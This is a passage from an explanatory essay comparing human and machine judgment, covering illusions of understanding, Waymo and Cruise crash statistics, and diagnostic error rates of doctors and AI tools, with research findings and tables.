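People may also favour human judgment because they think they know how it works. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) begins with the case of Eric Loomis, an American who received a six-year sentence partly because an algorithm estimated that he would reoffend. Loomis appealed because its developer kept the algorithm secret, so he couldn't find out how it had produced the estimate. Judges also assess defendants without explaining how they do it, but few people complain that they can't see how a judge thinks.

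Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people only think they understand the judge. In three experiments, they asked about 1,200 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm makes a certain decision. Some gave their rating straight away, while others first had to explain, step by step, how the decision is made. Earlier research had found that explaining everyday devices in this way makes people less confident that they understand them.

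| Decision | Person, rated at once | Algorithm, rated at once | Person, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge or algorithm predicts reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| A recruiter or algorithm assesses video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| A radiologist or algorithm reads a scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People who gave their ratings immediately felt that they understood the human much better than the machine. Having to explain lowered both ratings, but it lowered the human's by about twice as much or more, which nearly closed the gap for judges and radiologists. Some of the gap remained for recruiters, whose work many people have seen as job applicants.

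The researchers think that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person makes it the same way. In an experiment with 400 people, they told some that predicting reoffending is easy and that ordinary people are good at it, and told others the reverse. Those told it was easy overestimated their understanding of a judge by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 for those told it was hard. The same information made no reliable difference to how they saw the algorithm. In another experiment, people who first had to list what made them different from a radiologist lost most of their illusion of understanding radiologists.

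This evidence is about understanding, and a person who understands a decision poorly can still be right that it is a good one. However, Bonezzi and colleagues report from an additional experiment, on recruitment, that the illusion leads to greater trust in human decisions. It could also make human mistakes easier to forgive, because someone who thinks he can follow a radiologist's reasoning may see a missed tumour as a slip he might have made himself.

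### Rating work done with an AI

People do more and more of their work with machines, which makes their self-ratings harder to interpret. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024; journal issue February 2026), 246 people used an AI to solve 20 logic problems from the law school admission test. They scored three points higher than a comparison population had without AI, but overestimated their own scores by four points. A second study, with 452 people, gave the same results.

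Fernandes and colleagues used a computational model of how well individual AI users judged their own answers, and found no Dunning–Kruger pattern, the difference between weak and strong performers that researchers usually see on this test. Everyone tended to overestimate their performance. Kruger and Dunning's students, who took a similar 20-question test without help, had overestimated their average score by less than half a point. They were a small group at a selective university, so the comparison is rough, but the AI users seem to have been much worse at judging their own performance.

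The dual burden offers one possible reason. It predicts that people who can solve a problem can also tell when they have failed to solve it. If the AI solves the problem, a person's score no longer depends much on her own skill, and she may accept a fluent explanation without working through the logic. Her confidence would come from how convincing the answer sounds, which is the same for strong and weak reasoners. This would be automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking, and participants would be overrating the machine's answers as well as themselves.

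People who knew more about AI were more confident about their scores and estimated them less accurately. Training in how the technology works may therefore not be enough to correct self-ratings, at least when it doesn't include checking answers.

The Dunning–Kruger pattern reappears when people have to judge an AI's answers from their own knowledge. Liao, Chuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Knowing*, tested 506 people on how well they could assess the accuracy of health information written by an AI. Low performers overestimated their ability and high performers underestimated theirs, and the size of the mismatch depended on how much participants knew about cancer, the topic of the texts. Luck in the scores may explain part of this, as it does elsewhere.

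## Self-driving cars: reported crashes and miles driven

Most drivers think they are better than average, but driving is one of the few skills that people can judge without relying on self-ratings. American police have recorded crashes for decades, governments estimate how many miles people drive, and since 2021 companies have had to report crashes involving their automated cars. In principle, anyone can compare crashes per mile for people and machines, but many people know self-driving cars mainly from the news.

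### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a power substation cut off electricity to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across about a third of the city. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis there. It had programmed them to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes also sent a request to remote staff to confirm it was safe to go. Requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Fortune (2025) described videos on social media of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

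In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin points out that no Waymo crashed that night and nobody was injured. He adds that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers, and that this did not make the news. His figure is a little high for 2025. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates 36,640 deaths that year, or about 100 a day (*Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*), and 16,750 in the first half of 2026, or about 93 a day (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*).

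Slotkin's contrast illustrates what makes news, but it doesn't show whether people or self-driving cars drive better. Americans drive about 9 billion miles a day, while Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week. Waymo's cars could therefore kill far more people per mile than human drivers do and still kill nobody on most days.

*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. It also reports that some cars blocked emergency crews and public transport. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, emergency workers once waited on hold for 53 minutes before reaching anyone at the company. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, Waymo emphasised that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Together, the numbers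 of stops and crossings suggest that long stops were common.

The reaction after a Waymo hit KitKat, a well-loved San Francisco cat, is a clearer example of selective outrage. People called for the company's cars to be taken off the road. A Semafor columnist thought that a human driver who hit KitKat would have caused much less anger.

### The federal count

The main official record of automated-car crashes comes from an order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and has since amended three times. The order now requires 106 companies to report a crash if an automated system was in use during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a tow truck removes the automated car, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report, usually if the damage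 is likely to exceed $1,000 or the automated car hit something.

Companies do not have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* therefore warns that a company with more crashes than another may simply have driven many more miles. Slotkin calls the crash data "a numerator with no denominator". Several organisations asked for changes to the order in 2026, and NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that adding mileage would alter the order's purpose. The agency uses the reports as an early warning of defects and does not intend them for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It expects about 5,400 reports a year from cars that do all the driving themselves.

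The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person stays responsible. Manufacturers report different shares of these crashes because some receive data from the car within moments of a crash, while others learn of it only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. A manufacturer with better data can therefore look more dangerous than its rivals.

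Data on human drivers' crashes usually come from police reports, and drivers often don't call the police. Waymo cites NHTSA estimates that 60 percent of crashes with only property damage and 32 percent of crashes with injuries go unreported. (Another part of the same web page gives 69.7 percent for property damage.) Driverless cars have cameras and other sensors running constantly, and their operators are legally required to report crashes. If a driverless fleet had as many property-damage crashes per mile as human drivers and reported them all, its reported crash rate would be two and a half times the human rate, because police hear of only 40 in every 100 such crashes by human drivers.

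The two records are also based on different definitions of a crash. NHTSA's order counts contact that allegedly causes any damage as a crash, although since 2025 companies have been able to leave out some minor ones. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41 percent of the collisions Waymo reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Few human drivers would report such a minor collision to the police.

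### Building a human benchmark

A fair comparison needs a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of people on the same task under comparable conditions. Waymo's researchers have published a method for constructing one that other companies could also use.

Researchers comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers first choose outcomes that both sets of crash records capture reasonably well, such as an injury or an inflated airbag, and leave out minor scrapes. They then take police-reported crashes and estimated mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways because the comparison covers Waymo's driving on ordinary streets.

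The unit of counting also affects the comparison. A fleet's record includes every crash any of its cars was in, while a count of crashes in the general population records a collision between two drivers only once. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or about 1.8 vehicles per crash. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, and the second rate is the right one to compare with a fleet's.

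The researchers then adjust for where in a city the cars drive. Busy central streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, so they weight each area's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Finally, they raise the human rate for crashes with any injury to allow for crashes that go unreported to police. If police hear of 68 in every 100, the recorded number is divided by 0.68.

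A hypothetical city shows how much these steps matter. Human drivers there have 3 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 1 in the suburbs, where they do four fifths of their driving. A robotaxi fleet does four fifths of its driving in the centre and has 1 injury crash per million miles.

| Human rate used for comparison | Injury crashes per million miles | How the fleet looks |
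|---|---|---|
| Crashes, whole city | 0.78 | 29% worse |
| Crashed vehicles, whole city | 1.40 | 29% better |
| Weighted by where the fleet drives | 2.60 | 62% better |
| Corrected for unreported crashes | 3.82 | 74% better |

The fleet's record is the same in every row, but each correction in this example makes the human drivers look worse. That is a good reason to examine the corrections closely when the company that benefits from them has chosen them.

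Waymo's advantage holds up fairly well without the allowance for unreported crashes. In injury crashes, it would fall from 82 percent to about 74 percent. In airbag crashes, it is also 82 percent, and that figure includes no such allowance. Differences between cities matter more. The estimated rate for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Even so, Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, about a third of the human rate in Phoenix.

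### Waymo's record

In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo applied the method to 56.7 million driverless miles, up to the end of January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmark for all three main outcomes, which were any reported injury, an inflated airbag, and a serious injury or death. The largest reduction was at intersections, where crashes with injuries were 96 percent less frequent. Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types studied.

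The number of miles driven has almost quintupled since then. Quartz reported 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million miles, up to March 2026. Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
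| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% fewer |

These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. Slotkin describes three severe crashes in which two people died and one was seriously hurt, and says the Waymo was not at fault in any of them. In one, a driver going about 98 miles an hour through central San Francisco set off a seven-car pile-up that reached an empty Waymo.

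Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes. It had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 169, and 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404. Some of the overall benefit might come from the cars driving empty between rides, with no occupant to injure. But their airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell just as much.

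### Limits of the comparison

Waymo collects the data, pays the researchers and chooses the method, and Quartz notes that critics want more independent evaluations. But the results are hard to dismiss as advertising, because the crashes come from legally required reports, journals have reviewed the method, and Waymo publishes the files needed to repeat the calculation. Insurance claims offer another check. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models with modern safety equipment.

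Another source of error is harder for people outside Waymo to check. Waymo uses the police report to decide whether a crash was serious, and it marks the severity as unknown if it has not obtained the report in time. With only three serious crashes on record, a few missing reports would change the percentage reduction. If there had been six, the reduction would be 90 percent.

The comparison also applies only to the conditions in which Waymo drives, on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand in cities with little snow. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, because no agency knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Waymo's figures can therefore support the claim that replacing the present mix of drivers in those cities would prevent injuries, but they can't establish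 how much safer the cars are than a careful driver who is sober and alert.

Deaths are too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's total mileage. Slotkin counted two in crashes involving its cars, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths. When its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a simulation made by the developer is weaker evidence than miles on the road.

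Waymo's results are weak evidence about other companies. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also run robotaxis, but the law does not require them to publish the data that Waymo publishes voluntarily. A company with a good record has more reason to release its mileage than one with a bad record, so the public figures for driverless cars may come mainly from companies with good records. Slotkin wants the government to require crash rates per mile from every operator and check them against police and insurance records.

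### How safe is safe enough

Even if the figures are right, many people would still refuse to ride in a self-driving car. *How safe is safe enough?*, published in 2021 by the psychologists Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan, reports three preregistered studies with 4,566 people on how safe self-driving cars would have to be before people gave up driving for them. They concluded that people demand far more than the safety of an average driver, partly because of algorithm aversion and partly because they rate their own driving so highly. A woman who believes she is safer than nearly every other driver would expect to be less safe in a car that is only somewhat safer than average. Both tendencies proved hard to change, and Shariff and his colleagues suggested that advocates of self-driving cars may have been wrong to emphasize safety so much.

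Some of these drivers are right about themselves. As with the typists in the earlier example, a few very bad drivers can pull down the average. Someone who never drives drunk, never looks at a phone and obeys speed limits probably has a lower crash rate than the average, which includes drivers who do otherwise. Such a driver has good reason to want a car that is much safer than average.

Whether a good driver would be safer in a self-driving car depends on how much safer than average the car is. If the car has half the average injury-crash rate, a driver who is truly three times as safe as average would be right to keep driving herself. If its rate is 82 percent below average, she would have to be more than five times as safe as average. A few people may be that safe, but it's hard to believe that everyone who would refuse to ride in the car is. Even a careful driver who would gain little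 from riding in a Waymo might gain a good deal if the drunk driver behind her rode in one.

### Blame in court and in shared control

In court, a judge has to assign responsibility for one crash rather than choose between two kinds of driver. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski and former magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich gave 933 trial judges descriptions of injuries involving either a self-driving or a human-driven vehicle. The judges assigned more liability to the self-driving vehicle and treated the injuries it caused as more serious.

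The first result might be defensible. A company that sells a self-driving system may owe the public more than an individual driver does, and making it pay could encourage it to improve thousands of cars at once. The second result is harder to defend, since a broken leg hurts just as much whoever was driving. These were professionals with practice in setting aside irrelevant facts.

The opposite bias appears when a person and a machine share the driving. Edmond Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), asked people about hypothetical cases in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in control and the other was supposed to step in if necessary, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and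 a machine both erred, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers feared that the public would underreact to faulty automation, and that juries alone would not do enough to regulate it.

The two findings are compatible because the self-driving vehicle in the judges' experiment replaced a human driver, while Awad's cases also involved a person who could be blamed. Driver-assistance systems, which millions of cars now have, are like Awad's cases, and manufacturers may never hear about crashes involving them. People could therefore judge robotaxis too harshly and driver assistance too leniently.

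### Judging one crash at a time

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of driverless cars, argues in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that averages will not decide whether the public accepts them. He considers the overall balance of harm an important measure, but he expects people to ask whether they would have avoided each dramatic crash in the news themselves. People who judge the cars this way give them almost no credit for the crashes that never happened. Companies encourage this by advertising their cars as safer than a human driver, because readers then make that comparison for each crash they read about.

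His main example is an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A hit-and-run driver struck a woman, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet.

Koopman finds five failures in the sequence:

- The car accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, as the human driver in the next lane did.
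- It did not respond when that driver hit her, although its sensors had registered the impact.
- It braked too late to avoid her, though stopping in time would have taken faster reactions than an alert person has.
- Neither the car nor Cruise's support staff called the emergency services, as far as Koopman could tell, though a passer-by did.
- After stopping, it drove on with her underneath.

A human driver might have made any of the first four mistakes. Koopman thinks no reasonable driver would have made the fifth, because anyone who had just seen a person go under the car would have remembered it and felt the wheels meet resistance.

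Koopman's case would hold even if the public were good at statistics. A driver who runs a red light and kills somebody is responsible even after thirty years of safe driving. Koopman lists negligent driving and the transfer of risk from some people to others among the concerns that a lower total of injuries does not settle. In his most extreme example, robotaxis cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 40, but all 40 are horrific deaths that no human driver would have caused. He doubts that this will happen, but he thinks it would be hard to persuade people that the trade was acceptable. If the cars are only 10 percent safer than people, or even twice as safe, there will be many more than 40 such deaths.

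He is probably right about how people will react, and he is right that a low average does not excuse negligence. But judging crash by crash, however carefully, is a flawed way to find out who drives better. The example below uses invented results for 1,000 dangerous situations.

| | Human would have crashed | Human would not have crashed |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine crashes** | 5 | 5 |
| **Machine does not crash** | 40 | 950 |

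Suppose a self-driving car crashes ten times over the same miles in which a human driver would have crashed 45 times. A reader who studies all ten crashes will correctly conclude that a human would have avoided half of them. The reader can still wrongly prefer the human driver, because the 40 crashes that only the car avoided never happened and so were never reported.

Cruise's collapse is also weak evidence that a single crash can ruin a company with a good safety record, because Cruise's report to federal regulators left out the dragging. The company later admitted responsibility and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. California suspended its driverless permits, and its chief executive resigned before General Motors closed the business. Koopman sets the omission aside to concentrate on the driving, but nobody can know how the public would have judged Cruise if it had been honest. He would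 like the industry to rely less on claims about saved lives and more on openness and accountability.

A single strange failure can still deserve more attention than its share of the injuries suggests, because cars in a fleet run the same software. If one Cruise car could lose track of a person beneath it, the others presumably could too. Waymo treated some of its own failures as fleet-wide problems. It changed the software in all its cars after an empty one drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026, and recalled the software in June after several cars entered closed stretches of highway.

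The blackout was a failure of this kind, since many cars stopped for the same reason at the same time, when the city most needed clear roads. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles. Crash rates would not have revealed that pattern, because a car can block a fire engine without touching it.

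## Medical diagnosis: tolerated and measured error rates

Many drivers want self-driving cars to be far safer than the average driver, and staff at a Danish hospital set a similar standard for software that reads X-rays. When Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg University Hospital in Copenhagen introduced an algorithm that diagnoses osteoarthritis of the knee, the algorithm got the first patient wrong. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) write that they were surprised at how sceptical the mistake made them. They had spent almost a year planning the project and had already tested the algorithm against the hospital's specialists, with satisfactory results.

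At a morning meeting in February 2022, researchers in a radiology department asked their colleagues, including secretaries and administrators, how often people who report on knee X-rays may make mistakes about osteoarthritis, and how often AI may. The 44 respondents answered anonymously on their phones. On average, they would tolerate errors in 11.3 percent of cases from people and 6.8 percent from AI.

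The survey was small and informal, and everyone answered the question about people first. Lenskjold and colleagues also excluded one outlier, who would have accepted error rates of 30 percent for people and 80 percent for AI. Including that person narrows the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the gap would then just miss statistical significance.

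The answers are most interesting next to the measured error rates, which come from an earlier comparison with expert readings of knee X-rays.

| Reader of the knee X-ray | Error rate staff would tolerate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11.3% | 10–14% |
| The algorithm | 6.8% | 13% |

The staff had realistic expectations of people, but they wanted AI to make little more than half as many mistakes, so an algorithm exactly as good as their colleagues would not have met their standard. The algorithm's mistake on the first patient was weak evidence against it. With a 13 percent error rate, it had about a one in eight chance of getting that patient wrong, and an algorithm that met the staff's standard would still have had a one in fifteen chance.

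Some strictness toward the algorithm was reasonable. The manufacturer intended it to assist a human reader, but the hospital used it to sort patients, and a specialist looked at the X-rays only later. Regulators usually approve such software in a fixed form, so it will keep making the same mistake on the same image. On the other hand, knee osteoarthritis is not life-threatening, and even experts disagree about which X-rays show it, so some of the "errors" by both the algorithm and human readers are differences of opinion.

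In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants accepted missed cancers far more readily from a radiologist than from an AI, because they saw making mistakes as human. Most expected medical technology to make no mistakes. Two gave the better reason that a radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day, while a flaw in the software could affect everyone it screens.

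### Expecting errors and refusing to accept them

A much larger survey suggests that people are strict about errors in general. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 adults in Germany. For example, interviewers asked them to imagine 100 offenders who would commit another crime, then to say how many of the 100 a computer program would wrongly clear and how many such mistakes would be acceptable.

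People estimated that algorithms get about one decision in four wrong, but would accept errors in only 5 to 7 percent of decisions. Their estimates were still too optimistic for COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. Given one person who will reoffend and one who won't, COMPAS gives the future offender the higher risk score 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. People's answers implied 75 percent on average, and 61 percent of people clearly overrated the program. The average answer for Germany's main credit score was almost exactly right, but there were large mistakes in both directions, with 45.5 percent of people overrating the score and 33 percent underrating it.

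Rebitschek and colleagues found no consistent double standard. They randomly assigned people to answer about either an algorithm or a human expert, and the two groups expected and accepted similar numbers of errors. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors in every hundred from humans, while younger people were more lenient toward algorithms. The Danish staff answered about both in turn, which makes people more likely to compare them. The pooled experiments on attitudes to AI found about twice as much aversion when each participant saw both the human and the machine.

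Even when people tolerate few errors, most of the cases a program flags can be false alarms if what it predicts is rare. About 21 in every 1,000 German borrowers default within a year. On average, people would let a program that predicts defaults miss one of the 21 and wrongly flag 58 of the other 979. Such a program would flag 78 people, 58 of whom would have paid their debts. The same arithmetic applies to any medical test for a rare disease.

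### How often doctors are wrong

The rate of human error in diagnosis depends on the cases and on what counts as an error. In *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2017), the radiologist Adrian Brady put the everyday rate at 3 to 5 percent of imaging studies and noted that many targeted studies of errors find much higher rates. Lenskjold and colleagues cite 3 to 6 percent for X-rays in general.

Much of the variation in measured error rates comes from the denominator. *Artificial intelligence-guided distal radius fracture detection on plain radiographs* compares an AI with an orthopaedic surgeon at spotting broken wrists. On front-view images, the surgeon was wrong 5.1 percent of the time and the AI 4.1 percent. On side-view images, the surgeon was wrong 3.9 percent of the time and the AI 5.2 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

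The surgeon's 5.1 percent error rate combines missed fractures with false alarms. The surgeon missed 23 of 224 fractures, or 10 percent, and saw a fracture in 5 of 330 intact wrists, or 1.5 percent. In a clinic where only one X-ray in twenty showed a fracture, the same surgeon would be wrong on about 2 percent of X-rays while still missing 10 percent of fractures.

Missed diagnoses outside radiology are harder to count, because a patient who goes to another doctor may never tell the first one about the mistake. *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) combined three studies of American medical records, some of which searched for warning signs such as an unexpected return visit soon after an appointment. It estimated that about 5 percent of American adults, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. *Diagnostic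 Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues, 2022), a research review for an American government agency, estimated that 5.7 percent of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error. Emergency doctors objected that this estimate relied on a few studies from other countries.

The error rate also varies widely between diseases. In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, published online in 2023, Newman-Toker and another team estimated that doctors miss 1.5 percent of heart attacks but 62 percent of spinal abscesses, which are rare and often begin with ordinary back pain. Doctors would therefore do much worse on a test made up of spinal abscesses than on one made up of heart attacks.

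### Microsoft's cases from a medical journal

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), most medical AI takes in all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO instead decides step by step what to ask and which tests to order, using a language model that plays a panel of doctors. For example, one doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, and another looks for evidence against the most likely one.

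The test used 304 cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which chooses them for their difficulty and teaching value. In one, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the project, describes how each article was turned into a simulation. The doctor or AI reads two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name a disease. A separate language model holds the full case and reveals only what is asked for. If the article doesn't mention a test, this model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the doctor or AI was on the wrong track. Another model grades the diagnosis, accepting it if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one.

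In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 general practitioners and hospital generalists from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. The doctors were not allowed to look anything up, partly because they might have found the published case. They spent about 12 minutes on each patient and got 20 percent right. The best doctor got 41 percent right, and the most accurate version of MAI-DxO got 85.5 percent. MAI-DxO did comparably well on the newest cases, most of which appeared after its underlying model's training data ended, so its accuracy probably didn't come just from memorized answers.

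The 2026 study made the comparison fairer by letting some doctors use textbooks and online references and by adding a second set of more typical cases from emergency departments. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, doctors without references | 83% | 22% |
| Journal cases, doctors with references | 83% | 36% |
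| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Looking things up, a normal part of a doctor's work, cut the machine's lead from 61 points to 47. The lead was 33 points on the emergency cases, where the machine did slightly worse than on the journal cases and the doctors did considerably better.

The way the journal chooses its cases could produce this pattern. Suppose a doctor and a machine each see the same 1,000 patients and each misdiagnose 100, but only 10 patients are in both groups. An editor who wants puzzling cases publishes the 100 that the doctor got wrong. The machine gets 90 of them right and the doctor none, although the two are equally accurate overall. An editor who collected the machine's 100 failures would make the doctor look just as superior. Real journal cases are not all doctors' failures, but editors do choose them because doctors find them hard, regardless of whether machines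 do.

Nori and colleagues also note that medicine is too large for one person to master, so a family doctor who suspects a rare cancer sends the patient to an oncologist. Because the journal's cases cover every specialty, Nori and colleagues ask whether an AI system should be compared with a whole hospital team. The 2026 study made the comparison only with individual doctors.

The emergency figure is the better guide to ordinary work, but it does not measure how often doctors are wrong in practice. It implies a 53 percent failure rate on typical emergency cases, about nine times the 5.7 percent rate of diagnostic error that Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated for real visits. Doctors in the simulation had to name the expected disease after a typed conversation with a computer. In a real emergency department they can examine the patient and call a colleague, and they often need only rule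 out anything dangerous and refer the patient elsewhere.

Every patient in the journal cases was ill, so Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would find disease in healthy people. For a system used mostly for minor complaints, this false-positive rate could matter more than skill with rare diseases, as the credit example suggests. The simulations also don't show whether patients would recover faster or live longer. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will use MAI-DxO and doctors will assess them independently.

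Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a separate study by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, also published in *Science*, in which a reasoning model made by OpenAI matched and often outperformed doctors. One experiment used the records of 76 real emergency patients. In one case, the model correctly proposed that the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained their heart inflammation. Using real cases brought the study closer to practice, but the model only gave second opinions on written records and did not treat anyone.

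### When radiologists beat the tools

Radiologists outperformed AI in some earlier trials. In 2022, *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* compared a commercial AI tool with 26 radiologists who had recently passed the Fellowship examination. On mock versions of the part that tests rapid reading of X-rays, the radiologists averaged 84.8 percent and the tool 79.5 percent.

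The researchers also looked at 148 X-rays that more than 90 percent of the radiologists had read correctly. The tool got 14 of them wrong. It read a pelvis with Paget's disease, a bone disorder, as normal, because its developers had not trained it to recognise the condition. It also reported a fracture in a child's healthy shoulder, which all 26 radiologists had read correctly. These errors are useful examples of the tool's limits, but the group was bound to do well on X-rays chosen because most radiologists had read them correctly, so the tool's 91 percent on this set is a respectable score.

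Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested four commercial tools on chest X-rays from 2,040 Danish patients. The tools found most of the disease but raised more false alarms than the radiologists did in their reports. The tools are a few years old, and newer ones may do better.

The average can also hide how AI and human readers complement each other. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a preliminary study from Singapore, counted which reader was right when the AI and a human disagreed about a mammogram. In 319 disagreements with senior specialists, the AI was right in 174 and the specialist in 145. In 838 disagreements with the most junior readers, the AI was right in 560.

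A specialist who remembered only the 145 readings would think the AI hopeless, and one who remembered only the 174 might stop checking it. The balance would probably be different in routine screening, because this set evidently contained far more cancers than usual and the AI's main advantage was that it missed fewer of them. In the disagreements, the AI gave 79 false alarms and the specialists gave 17, and false alarms are a bigger problem when nearly every woman is healthy.

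### Following wrong advice

Many hospitals show the AI's suggestion to a doctor, who then decides. This helps only if the doctor can tell when to overrule the AI. Otherwise, automation bias can lead the doctor to accept its mistakes.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. Each image came with a suggestion that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's. After ten practice images with correct suggestions, the radiologists read 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions.

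| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to reject it, but they still erred more than half the time.

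The researchers included far more wrong suggestions than a usable product would give, because they needed enough to see how people react. The experiment shows how much damage one bad suggestion can do, but not how often this would happen in a clinic. If the software were wrong in 5 percent of cases instead of 30, an inexperienced reader who behaved in the same way would be right about 77 percent of the time. That would be an improvement only if the reader were right less often alone.

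*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed studies that compared decisions made with and without decision-support software. Wrong advice from the software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. A doctor who would misjudge 20 cases in 100 alone would therefore misjudge about 25 after wrong advice. This effect is much smaller than the mammography results might suggest, though the software was older and less persuasive than a modern chatbot.

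Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for those who saw only sound advice. The study had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

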